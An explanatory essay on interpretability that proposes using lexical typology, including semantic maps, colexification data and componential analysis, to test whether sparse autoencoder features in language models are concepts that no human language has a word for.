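# Using lexical typology to test whether a model's features are new concepts

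## What is a feature in a language model, and why might it be a new concept?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To make a prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers from the words it is given. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how these networks work internally, search those numbers for *features*, which are directions or units that they can read as representing something. They have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, misspelled words and flattery. Almost every feature described so far matches an idea people already had. Some researchers suspect that this reflects how the field has searched, and that other features represent concepts no human language has a word for.

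Lexical typology, the branch of linguistics that compares how languages divide meanings among words, may offer a way to check whether a feature is a new concept. Linguists who meet an unfamiliar word have to decide whether it has a meaning of its own or repackages meanings that other languages also express, and researchers face much the same question about an unfamiliar feature.

### Activations and directions

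A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand, called the token's *activations*. The list defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and differences in meaning tend to correspond to directions in that space. In a well-known example from work by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013, the arrow for "king", minus the arrow for "man", plus the arrow for "woman", is close to the arrow for "queen".

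The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that a model represents each feature as a direction, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activations extend along that direction. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) treat linearity as a useful simplification that holds in many cases but not all.

Researchers who looked for features in single neurons found that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more features to encode than it has dimensions, so it represents them as overlapping directions, and activating one feature slightly activates others.

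### The sparse autoencoder

The tool that researchers most often use to pull these directions apart is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second and much simpler network. They train it to rewrite the language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*. For an activation vector h, the SAE computes:

a = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + c

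The first line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a matrix E, adds a constant b, and applies a function σ that turns negative values into zero. The result is one activation value per latent. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction d, adds everything up with another constant c, and so arrives at a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small:

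loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that without this penalty, a network this wide could just copy its input to its output, and we would learn nothing from it.

A toy case with two dimensions and three latents illustrates how the two terms affect the loss. Suppose the directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), both constants are zero, λ = 0.1, and the activation is h = (1.2, 1.6). The second latent alone, at strength 1.6, reconstructs h as (0, 1.6). The squared error is 1.44 and the penalty is 0.16, for a loss of 1.60. The first two latents together, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, reconstruct h perfectly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.28. The third latent alone, at strength 2.0, also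 reconstructs h perfectly, with a loss of 0.20. The penalty therefore favors the single latent whose direction matches that of h.

The toy example also shows why it is hard to establish that a feature is a new concept. The third direction is 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. If the first stood for "royal" and the second for "female", the third would be "queen", which is not a new concept. But every third direction in a plane is some mixture of the first two, so being a mixture does not by itself show that a direction isn't new. The same is true in thousands of dimensions if the mixture can include enough directions. A mixture therefore counts against a feature's novelty only if it uses few directions and matches the feature better than chance.

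Real SAEs are much larger, commonly with between 16,384 and 262,144 latents. The largest one that the AI company Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had about 34 million. Only a small number of latents fire on any one token, in the hundreds for the SAEs in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026). Many recent SAEs enforce this sparsity directly instead of using a penalty. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training again from a different random seed yields a dictionary with partly different latents, a problem that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines.

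### How a latent gets its label

An SAE's latents come without names. To find out what a latent responds to, people collect the texts on which its value is highest and look for what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy examples. A latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" has to do with mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" has to do with typos.

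Nobody can do this by hand for a hundred thousand latents, so a language model does it. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues set out in 2023, the model first reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on new texts. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

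For most purposes this is a sensible way to work. For finding new concepts it is close to useless, because whatever the latent responds to, the output is a phrase made of existing words. Some researchers build this into their definitions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify a concept with a natural-language description, and on that usage a latent beyond description has no concept at all. (They also recommend SAEs for discovering "unknown concepts", but they mean unknown to the researcher in advance. Their example is finding out that surprise predicts clicks on a headline, and surprise is hardly new.)

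A label can also score well without fitting the feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares a simple concept, starting with a given letter, with what SAEs learn. Across 36 SAEs and 26 letters, the SAE's grouping of tokens matched the letter in 5% of the 936 cases. In 55%, the grouping contained almost all the tokens that start with the letter but also many that don't, which made it 2.7 times as large. The SAEs had learned something like "this letter near the start", and the label scores didn't reflect the difference. Presumably no language has a word for that category, yet it is easy to describe, so the lack of a word for a feature is not in itself a reason for much excitement.

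A latent with a bad score could represent an alien concept, but there are many more ordinary explanations. Kim and colleagues distinguish several. The latent may fire on inputs with no pattern, two latents may split one concept along an arbitrary line, or the labeling model may miss a shared word ending or tone. There is no ground truth to settle which of these has happened.

A latent need not stand for a concept. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a label based on the texts that activate a latent is correlational, so it doesn't show how switching the latent off would change the computation. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents pushed the output toward a coherent cluster of tokens, according to a threshold that Liu and Deng chose. Some of the others may do internal routing, such as changing which positions in the text the next layer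 attends to.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a latent without using the texts that activate it. They insert the latent's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tune the later layers to describe it. This is faster and may reveal things that the texts don't show, but the description is still in ordinary language.

### Concepts with words and concepts without

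A *lexicalized concept* is one that at least one language expresses with a single conventional word or fixed expression. German has *Schadenfreude* for joy at another's misfortune, and Japanese has *komorebi* for sunlight filtering through trees. Both concepts count as lexicalized even though English speakers need a phrase to explain them. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) use both examples in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, but they accept only single words because people disagree about which phrases are conventional. Including fixed expressions is better for testing novelty because it counts more concepts as ones humans already have, which makes it harder to show that a concept is new.

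A *lexical gap* is a concept that a language can describe but has no word for. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), where English has only "blue". Hungarian has one word for an older brother and another for a younger one. A latent that fired only on older brothers might look like a new concept to a researcher who checked it against an English dictionary, even though Hungarian already has a word for it. So a gap in English, or in any ten languages, is weak evidence that a concept is new to people.

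*Lexical typology* is the systematic comparison of how languages divide meanings among words. Comparing Russian and English color words through English translations would build English categories into the result, so typologists use a *comparison grid*, a list of fine-grained senses that is independent of any one language. Three of their tools might carry over to features. A *semantic map* is a graph of senses drawn so that each word in the sample covers a connected region. A *colexification* database records which senses share a word form in which languages. *Inference of Partial Colexifications from Multilingual Wordlists* (2023) says that researchers can easily compute this from large multilingual word lists. *Componential analysis* describes word meanings as combinations of a small set of shared components, such as horse, female and adult for "mare".

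### The premise that machines have concepts of their own

The claim that machines have concepts humans lack is best known from a position paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). They describe a space M of machine concepts that overlaps with a space H of human concepts. M − H holds the concepts only machines have, and H − M holds those only humans have. They expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection, so that a machine's version of "sentiment" is not quite ours. They conclude that people need new words for machine concepts, and reject the reply that a long enough description in existing words would do.

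Hewitt and colleagues assume, rather than show, that M − H contains anything, and they say openly that "we take this as a premise." Their main illustration is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players. They write that AlphaGo "may have had a general concept" behind the move. Their experiments address a different question, whether a newly trained word can steer a language model toward longer or more varied answers. It can, but that would be true even if the model had no concepts that people lack.

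In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the stronger possibility that a model might contain distinctions that no human concept adequately captures, whatever words we coin. A new combination of familiar concepts doesn't qualify, since anyone who knows about women and fish, for example, can understand what a mermaid is.

They offer a formal argument that there is room for such things. Treat a model's possible internal states as an infinite set. Every subset of states is a possible distinction, and by Cantor's theorem there are uncountably many subsets. Finite descriptions are only countable. So most possible distinctions have no finite description. (In a real network, with finite precision and N possible states, there are 2^N distinctions, and describing most of them would take impossibly long.)

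The mathematics is correct, but it provides almost no evidence that a model's features are new concepts. The same count applies to a thermometer with a continuous scale, and nobody thinks thermometers have new concepts. The answer depends on which distinctions a trained model actually uses, and Pierucci and colleagues leave that as an open empirical question.

Their more interesting argument is about sampling. Most interpretability methods start from a concept that a person has specified, or judge their results by whether a person can label them. These methods will find familiar concepts whether or not unfamiliar ones exist. This seems right, and it means that having found only human concepts so far is weak evidence that there are no others. But the argument gives no positive reason to believe that unfamiliar concepts exist.

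### New ideas in the output are a different matter

By late 2026, AI systems had clearly produced new ideas. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, quotes text messages in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a value as a long string that one can check by looking at a few places. She called this one "alien craziness" and said it was neither of the codes that a specialist would have expected.

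The construction appears in the model's output, which doesn't show which features the model used to produce it, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence for M − H. The proof has a version for the proof checker Lean, where each definition must be built from earlier ones, so in one strict sense the new code is made entirely of old parts. The model could have reached it by combining familiar features over many steps, as human mathematicians do when they invent something, or it could have relied on an internal feature for which mathematicians have no counterpart. Moshkovitz's remarks are consistent with both explanations, and Aaronson reports nothing about the model's activations. Move 37 is also an output that either explanation could account for.

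A model's text can also look ordinary even if some of its features match no human concept. Such a feature might only help predict where commas go, so someone has to examine the feature itself to learn whether it is new.

### What direct evidence there is

As of December 2026, no study appears to have used a semantic map, colexification data or componential analysis to test whether a language model's features are new concepts. The full test is therefore a proposal, though researchers have measured some of its parts.

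The closest work on lexical gaps is by Jung and colleagues, who took Korean and English adjectives for emotions and measured how close each word was to its nearest neighbor in the other language inside bilingual language models. They repeated the measurement in 4,000 variants of the embedding space for each direction of translation. Words without a single-word translation had weaker matches in 94% of the variants from Korean to English and in 97% from English to Korean. So a model's geometry does show some trace of where one language has a word that another lacks. But every item on their list was already a word, so the method can't find concepts that have no word. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares the geometry of a translation model for 200 languages with colexification data, but it also starts from human concepts.

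Pierucci and colleagues start from the model. They would count an internal structure as a candidate for a new concept if researchers can find it reliably across contexts, if intervening on it changes the model's behavior, and if the available methods give only a weak or unstable account of its meaning. The first two conditions are demanding and sensible. Typology might help with the third, because a latent could meet it merely by having a meaning that Hungarian has a word for and English, the language of its label, does not.

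## Does a concept without a word count as new?

A concept can be "new" in several senses, and a test for one may not settle the others. The table lists five grades of novelty, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| The concept has no … | Example | Tool that could address it |
|---|---|---|
| word in English | an older brother | colexification data, semantic maps |
| word in any documented language | things to take from one's home during a fire | the same two, as far as their samples reach |
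| short description | the exact placement of the chairs around one table | componential analysis, roughly |
| equivalent combination of lexicalized concepts | density, for a child who has only a general idea of heaviness | componential analysis |
| way for people to learn it | no confirmed example | none of the three |

The word lists behind a colexification database can show that some language has a word for a sense, but only if linguists have recorded the language and the comparison grid includes the sense. Researchers would use componential analysis to test whether a feature is a *recombination*, meaning that a few lexicalized concepts, combined by a stated rule, reproduce it better than chance controls do. The number of concepts needed would also roughly indicate how long a description of the feature must be.

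The grades aren't strictly ordered. A rule with a million arbitrary exceptions combines only familiar concepts, but nobody could learn it. The example of density comes from childhood because any concept that an adult reader could recognize by name already has a word.

Adversarial examples, where one meaningless change to an input makes a model fail badly, might involve concepts that people can't learn. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will never be able to reason about such examples. By contrast, four top grandmasters learned the chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero.

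### From "no word" to "new"

People have far more concepts than words. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) studied categories that people make up to reach a goal, such as things to save from a fire, which include children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These categories don't follow the groups of properties that usually occur together, such as having feathers, flying and building nests, and most people rarely think of them.

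In one experiment, Barsalou gave people six items at a time and asked them to pick out the members of a category like "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia", then rank all six by how good an example each was. Across his experiments, ad hoc categories like this one had better and worse members, just as fruit and furniture do, and people agreed about the ranking equally well. Ad hoc categories were not firmly established in memory, but practice could establish them. After working with some of them for a week, without needing to coin a word for any, people could judge how many members of each they had just seen as well as they could for common categories.

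The number of concepts without words is unlimited, because any property X defines a category of things that have X. Only a few of these categories get words, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that a new word survives only if people find enough uses for it. So even if linguists had a perfect record of every language, a missing word would mostly show that people have seldom needed to mention something, not that they couldn't think of it.

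Barsalou also showed people members of a category and asked what the category was. For ad hoc categories, people had trouble answering and disagreed with each other, unless they also read about a situation in which the category would be useful. The situation didn't help with common categories. A language model that labels a latent using only the texts that activate it is much like the people who weren't given a situation, because it has no information about what the latent is for. Some latents that look polysemantic might therefore be coherent categories organized around a goal, such as predicting a certain kind of next word. This is speculation, but researchers could check it by also giving the labeling model the latent's effects on the output.

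A concept that has a word isn't necessarily old, either. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* gives the example of "number", which covered only positive integers early in the history of mathematics. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, go further and suggest that people construct every concept and word meaning afresh each time they use it. If they are right, the *reference lexicon*, the set of lexicalized concepts against which researchers would test a feature, can only hold averages over many uses.

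### From "built of known parts" to "not new"

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Anyone who can divide has all the parts of this concept, but somebody still had to notice that these numbers were worth picking out, and much of number theory followed. The same parts also define the whole numbers with exactly seven divisors, starting with 64 and 729, which have led to little. People discovered that one combination of these parts was worth studying and most others weren't, which they couldn't have learned from the definitions alone.

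A recombination test would correctly classify "prime number" as a combination of older concepts, but a model that came up with it would still have found something new.

Combinations can also change what a thinker is able to do. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, distinguish what a mind can express in principle from what it can express with limited time and memory. One of the models they discuss starts with basic concepts like CAUSE, GO and UP, and builds "x lifts y" as:

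LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP))

Suppose a learner can combine at most three concepts at once. It can express "lift", which combines CAUSE, GO and UP. It cannot express "x makes y lift z", because CAUSE(x, CAUSE(y, GO(z, UP))) uses four, counting CAUSE twice. But if the learner stores LIFT as a single unit, the same thought becomes CAUSE(x, LIFT(y, z)), which uses only two. The thought is then new in practice, even though the learner's original concepts could already express it in principle.

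*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a formal model of learners who store and reuse pieces of earlier solutions. It predicts that people who see the same evidence in different orders will form different concepts. So the combinations available to a learner depend on the learner's history as well as on the basic parts.

A latent could be a stored unit of this kind. If it turned out to be a recombination, that would be good evidence that people can express it, but not that anyone had thought of it or seen how it could be useful.

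### Can learning add anything except combinations?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onward that learning can't add basic concepts. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) explains his argument with a typical experiment on concept learning. The experimenter calls some cards "flurg" and tells the participant after each guess whether it was right. If "flurg" means green, the participant might first guess that it means circle, find out that a red circle isn't flurg, and eventually settle on green. But she couldn't have guessed green unless she could already think about green, so she has only learned a word for a concept she already had.

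If "flurg" meant "green or square", a participant could have built the concept from "green" and "square" during the experiment. In 1981 Fodor accepted this as learning, but he thought very few words have meanings that break down into parts, because attempts to define them have gone so badly. He concluded that nearly all the concepts that words express, including "carburetor", are innate.

Few people accepted this, and Fodor later found a version that doesn't depend on whether definitions exist. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, give a transcript of a symposium where he presented it. To learn the concept "bachelor", a person must confirm that it expresses the property of being an unmarried man. To do that, the person has to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can think about that already has the concept. Hence "you can't learn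 a concept you don't already have." (He allowed that people might acquire concepts in some other way. A duckling that imprints on its mother isn't testing a hypothesis.)

This version is weakest in what it means by having a concept. If being able to construct a concept counts as having it, then everyone who could divide had the concept of a prime number before anyone had thought of one. We can use "have" that way, but then we need another word for what changed when someone did think of prime numbers. Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring the degree to which someone has a concept, and reject the idea that people either have it or lack it. Someone who has just read that *fierljeppen* is a Dutch sport of vaulting canals with a pole has some of the concept, and a competitor has more.

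They also point out that Fodor's argument applies to neural networks. A network's structure fixes in advance which weight settings are possible, and training only selects among them. So if the argument shows that people never learn new concepts, it shows the same for language models. It therefore gives no reason to think that models do or don't have concepts people lack.

The psychologist Susan Carey gave the best-known reply in her 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts*. She argues that children do acquire concepts they could not have expressed before, by a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (Carey, 2011, *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*). Learners first pick up a set of symbols that have little meaning beyond their relations to one another, then gradually give them meaning by matching them to things they already understand.

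Her main example is counting. Infants can keep track of up to three or four objects, and they can estimate larger amounts, but not precisely enough to tell 10 from 11. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Shortly after they turn two, American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four", which at first means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They work out what "one" means, then "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". A year and a half to two years after they began reciting the list, they finally grasp that each word stands for one more than the word before, which gives meaning to the rest of the list.

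Density is the more useful example for thinking about features, because it has a simple definition, weight divided by volume. Many children say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. According to Carey, they have a single concept of heaviness that doesn't distinguish weight from density. They can learn to recite the formula, but they have no separate concept of weight to use in it. They have to acquire the two concepts together, for instance by realizing that if fifty grains of rice weigh something, one grain must too. So a concept can be definable from other concepts without being a combination of concepts the learner already had.

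In a commentary published with the précis, Lance Rips and Susan Hespos argue that if a child computes new concepts from old ones, the computation amounts to a translation between them, so the old concepts were already enough to express the new ones. Carey answers that the process is "language construction, not translation", because the child also draws on resources outside the old system, such as the memorized list.

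This reply seems partly right, because years of practice with a list of words do not define "seven" in terms an infant already has. But the answer then depends on which procedures count as translation. A test on features would have the same problem, so researchers need to choose the rule for combining words before they look at the results.

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object specifically to the counting example. "The next word means one more" is also true in systems that aren't the natural numbers, such as one where the words loop around like the hours on a clock. A child who ends up with the natural numbers must therefore have used something besides that rule. Rey (2014) makes the most general objection, in *Innate and Learned*. He argues that bootstrapping may explain how concepts come to show up in children's behavior, but only by presupposing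 the expressive power that Carey wants to explain. He doubts that any evidence about when children show a concept could settle what their minds were able to express beforehand. If he is right, watching a feature emerge during training presumably couldn't settle what a model was able to express beforehand either.

Rejecting Fodor doesn't require accepting Carey's account of the process. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree that people learn new basic concepts, but think that bootstrapping is several processes and that there are other ways to learn such concepts. Carey accepts that there are other ways.

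The dispute affects how to interpret a failed recombination test. If Fodor was right that most word meanings have no parts, most ordinary words, such as "carburetor", would fail the test too, so failing it wouldn't set a feature apart from them. Researchers can measure how often words fail by running the test on them. If Carey is right, people might still be able to learn a feature that fails, though perhaps slowly. Carey (2014) notes that many people never acquire some concepts despite years of teaching, and her précis reports that half of the college-bound students who take the SAT, an American entrance exam, don't understand fractions and decimals. So a claim that people can't learn a concept has to specify which people and how much teaching they had.

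### Would a long enough description do?

Hewitt and colleagues discuss the view that existing vocabulary is enough for understanding AI. People often extend their knowledge with a longer description instead of a new word, so on this view researchers only need a way to turn machine concepts into descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may be possible for any concept, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one," but reply that people also need to refer to things concisely. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

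This is a good reason to coin words, and much the same as the reason for storing "lift" as a unit. But it is not a reason to think the concepts are new, because "house" would be a useful word even if everybody could already describe a house.

The sufficiency view has its own problem, because a complete description of a latent always exists. The weights of the model and the SAE determine exactly when the latent fires, and anyone with enough time could do the arithmetic. Rule and Piantadosi argue that people probably have no expressive power left to gain in principle and are limited only by resources. If that's right, every feature can be described at length, and the interesting question is whether it has a description short enough to understand. Any cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary, but lexical gaps could provide a sense of scale. For example, Hewitt and colleagues take twelve words to explain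 the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable kind of coziness.

Carey's work suggests another reason to coin words for features. People can have a symbol for something before they understand it. Kepler coined *vis motrix* for whatever the sun gave off that moved the planets, and later filled in the details with analogies to light and magnetism. A name for a puzzling latent could serve the same purpose. It would only be a start, because being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean you understand it, as Hewitt and colleagues also say.

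The "unknown concepts" of Peng and colleagues are unknown only to the researcher, so they don't need new words. For example, one latent from speeches in Congress is labeled "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", which any voter would understand.

Peng and colleagues contrast this kind of search with tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance. SAEs have done poorly on those tasks. On 113 text classification tasks, for example, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues make a reasonable case that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, as long as words can describe them.

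## What can a semantic map show about a feature?

English speakers use *to* for a direction ("walk to the river"), a recipient ("give it to her"), a purpose ("stop to rest") and the person who experiences something ("it seems odd to me"). French speakers use *à* for all of these except purpose, and also to say who owns something. Each word's senses seem to belong together. Linguists make this more precise by using data from many languages to draw a semantic map, which shows which senses are neighbors. If a latent responds to several senses, researchers could check whether those senses are neighbors on the map.

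### Choosing the senses

A semantic map needs a comparison grid, which lists the senses to compare. Intuition is a poor guide to these senses, so François (2008), in *Semantic maps and the typology of colexification*, separates two senses when another language distinguishes them. English speakers may disagree, for example, about whether "frank" and "honest" are one sense of *straight* or two. The closest French word, *droit*, can mean "honest" but not "frank", so the grid lists them separately. If nine languages each use one word for horizontally straight and vertically straight, the grid has one sense for both until a tenth language uses two words. The linguist then splits the sense and rechecks the first nine.

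*Lexical typology and semantic maps* (Rakhilina, Ryzhova and Badryzlova, 2022) compares verbs of falling in about 40 languages. Russian *padat'* covers several kinds of falling, but Japanese uses *taoreru* for a tree that topples and *ochiru* for a cup that drops off a table, so those are separate senses. Nenets, a language of northern Russia, has one verb for falling on one's face and another for falling on one's back.

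Under this rule, a sense is on the grid only if some language has a word for it. A map could therefore show that a latent groups familiar senses in an unfamiliar way, but not that the latent responds to something no language has a word for.

The splitting rule partly avoids this problem. Suppose a latent fires on half of the sentences about toppling and divides their translations the same way. Linguists would split the sense if a newly described language made that distinction, and researchers could split the sense for the latent too. This would probably be more interesting than finding a latent that groups existing senses in an odd way.

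The senses on the grid are distinctions that linguists draw to compare languages, so they don't show how many meanings a word has for its speakers. German has *Tasche* for a sturdy bag and *Tüte* for a paper one, but Haspelmath (2022), in *Complexity of word meanings*, points out that English *bag* probably isn't ambiguous between them. Similarly, a latent that covers five senses on the grid isn't necessarily polysemantic, because it may have one broad meaning.

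### Drawing the links

Two rules determine the links. The *connectivity principle* requires the senses of each word to form a connected region, so that you can follow links from any of them to any other without passing through a sense the word lacks. The *economy principle* requires the map to use as few links as possible.

Georgakopoulos and Polis (2018), in *The semantic map model*, build a small map from words for trees and wood in Danish, French, German and Spanish. Spanish separates wood as a material from firewood, and French can separate small forests from large ones, so with "tree" the grid has five senses. Danish *træ* covers tree, wood and firewood. French *bois* covers wood, firewood and small forest. German *Holz* covers wood and firewood, and *Wald* covers both sizes of forest. Four links are enough to connect every word's senses:

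tree – wood – small forest – large forest, with firewood linked to wood

*Træ* covers both tree and firewood, but the map doesn't need to link these directly because the word also covers wood, which is linked to both. Without a direct link, the map predicts that any word for both tree and firewood will also cover wood, and a single counterexample in another language could refute this.

Haspelmath's 2003 map of dative functions, the senses around giving something to someone, makes similar predictions. Part of it is the chain purpose – direction – recipient – experiencer. Georgakopoulos and Polis (2022) explain in *New avenues and challenges in semantic map research* that purpose and experiencer aren't directly linked because no word in the data covers both without also covering direction and recipient. English *to* covers all four functions, and French *à* covers all but purpose.

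A linguist can also start from one sense instead of a whole field. François took "breathe", found the words for it in many languages, and listed everything else those words mean. The resulting network extends to "soul" and "spirit", which shows that many people have used one word for breathing and for things like the soul. An English speaker who found a latent that fired on both might call it polysemantic.

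Drawing a map by hand is practical for a handful of senses. With many more, finding the smallest possible set of links is computationally intractable, but in 2013 Regier, Khetarpal and Majid noticed that the problem is identical to one in epidemiology that already had a good approximate algorithm. *Computer-assisted approaches to semantic maps* (Georgakopoulos and Polis, 2019) explains the analogy. If five people catch the same disease, four meetings in a chain are enough to explain it, without all ten pairs having met. The people correspond to senses, the outbreaks to words and the meetings to links.

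The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever link helps the most words. Here is an example that Georgakopoulos and Polis work through in their 2022 article, with senses A to D:

| Word | Senses |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | B, C |
| 3 | A, B, D |
| 4 | A, B |
| 5 | B, C, D |

The algorithm first adds the link A–B, which helps connect the meanings of three words (1, 3 and 4). It then adds B–C and B–D, which each help connect the meanings of two words. Each word's meanings are now connected, so the algorithm stops. Word 5 covers both C and D, but no C–D link is necessary because they are already connected through B. On two real datasets, the algorithm's maps were at least as good as hand-drawn ones.

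Sometimes the data fit several maps equally well. If the only two words available both cover tree, wood and forest, any of the three senses could be the one in the middle. A latent that covered tree and forest but not wood would pass on two of the maps and fail on the one with wood in the middle. Data from more languages would help to choose between the maps, and so would considering what the words mean.

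### Maps made of distances

Croft and Poole proposed a different kind of map in 2008. It shows senses as points on a plane, and two senses are closer together the more words cover both. For each word, a straight line separates the senses it covers from the rest. When they mapped Haspelmath's data on indefinite pronouns, such as "somebody" and "anything", the points formed a horseshoe that matched the layout of his original map.

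Distance maps handle rare patterns better than graphs do, because a single odd word barely moves the points on a distance map but can add a link to a graph that looks just like any other. But distance maps only show which combinations of senses are unlikely, whereas a graph can rule some out, such as a word with senses 1 and 3 but not 2.

The points on a distance map can also be individual sentences. Bernhard Wälchli mapped 190 clauses about motion from the Gospel of Mark, placing two clauses close together if many of the 153 languages in his sample marked them the same way. This could be useful for features because nobody has to decide on a list of senses. Researchers could run a model on the same clauses and see whether the ones that activate a latent lie closer together than a random selection would. (These distances come from translations and have nothing to do with distances between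 a model's own vectors.)

### Treating a feature as a word

Researchers could test a latent on a graph by treating it as a word of an undescribed language. This is a proposal, and it would work roughly as follows:

1. Choose a published map and collect a few dozen sentences for each of its senses.
2. Run the model on them and record the latent's values on the relevant words. Choose a value above which the latent counts as firing.
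3. Choose a share, such as half, and mark a sense as covered if the latent fires on at least that share of its sentences.
4. Check whether the covered senses form a connected region.

All four of the English examples at the start of this section contain the word "to", so a latent that only detected that word would cover the whole chain and pass the test. To avoid this, researchers need sentences from languages that express the senses in different ways. For example, German speakers mark the recipient in "I gave him a book" by the form of "him", without a preposition. Researchers should also run the latent on ordinary text, because a latent that covers a connected range on the dative map could also fire on unrelated text, such as recipes.

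The cutoffs in steps 2 and 3 can determine the result. In a made-up example, a latent fires on 70% of the purpose sentences, 90% of the direction sentences, 45% of the recipient sentences and 60% of the experiencer sentences.

With a cutoff of 40%, the feature covers all four senses (purpose, direction, recipient and experiencer), so it passes. With 50%, it fails because it covers purpose, direction and experiencer but not recipient, which is needed to connect them on the map. With 65%, it covers only purpose and direction, which are connected, so it passes again. Researchers should therefore fix the cutoffs before looking at the results, or report the results for a range of cutoffs.

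### How often would a random feature pass?

Suppose a map is a chain of six senses, numbered 1 to 6, and a latent covers three of them at random. There are 20 possible triples, and only four are connected: 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5 and 4-5-6. So the latent has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If it covers two senses or five, the chance is 33%. If it covers one sense or all six, it always passes, so the test is uninformative.

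A 20% chance of passing is high when there are many latents to test. If each of the 16,384 latents in a small SAE covered three random senses of such a chain, about 3,300 would pass.

Extra links make the test easier, and so does a different arrangement of the same number of links:

| Map of six senses | Links | Connected triples, out of 20 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 4 | 20% |
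| Ring | 6 | 6 | 30% |
| One central sense linked to all the others | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Ring, with each sense also linked to the opposite one | 9 | 18 | 90% |
| Every link except three that have no sense in common | 12 | 20 | 100% |

With 12 of the 15 possible links, every triple passes, so the test can't rule out any latent of that size. With all 15, it can't rule out any latent at all. Typologists call such a map vacuous, and maps tend to get closer to this as data accumulate, because each unusual word can require another link.

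The share of possible ranges that are connected varies from map to map. Haspelmath's map of indefinite pronouns has nine senses, which allow 511 ranges, and 105 of those (about 21%) are connected. *Semantic Map Geometry* (Zwarts 2010) lists 13 connected ranges out of a possible 15 for a map whose four senses form a square, so a random range passes 87% of the time. Anyone who runs the test should calculate this figure for the map they use and for the number of senses the latent covers.

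Even then, random senses are probably too easy a comparison. Models tend to have similar activations for similar sentences, so a random direction in activation space may well have a connected range more often than a random set of senses does. Researchers could run the same test on a few thousand random directions and count how many pass. If latents don't pass more often than random directions do, the results reflect general properties of the model's activations and aren't evidence about its latents.

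### What a connected range means

If a latent passes and the map is strict enough for this to be surprising, the latent has a range that a word could have. The next step is to check whether any word has it. In Haspelmath's data, words had only 39 of the 105 connected ranges for indefinite pronouns. A latent with one of the other 66 would group senses in a way that no word in the sample does.

That would be a new grouping, but a modest one, because people already have words for each of the senses and could define the latent by listing them. There may also be an ordinary reason why the grouping is absent from the sample. Malchukov (2010), in *Analyzing Semantic Maps*, notes that languages often use one marker for the agent of an action and the instrument, or for the instrument and a companion, but not for all three. He suggests this is probably because listeners couldn't tell whether a person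 with this marker was doing the action or accompanying someone. Listeners don't have to interpret a latent, so it could cover the missing range of senses without representing anything strange.

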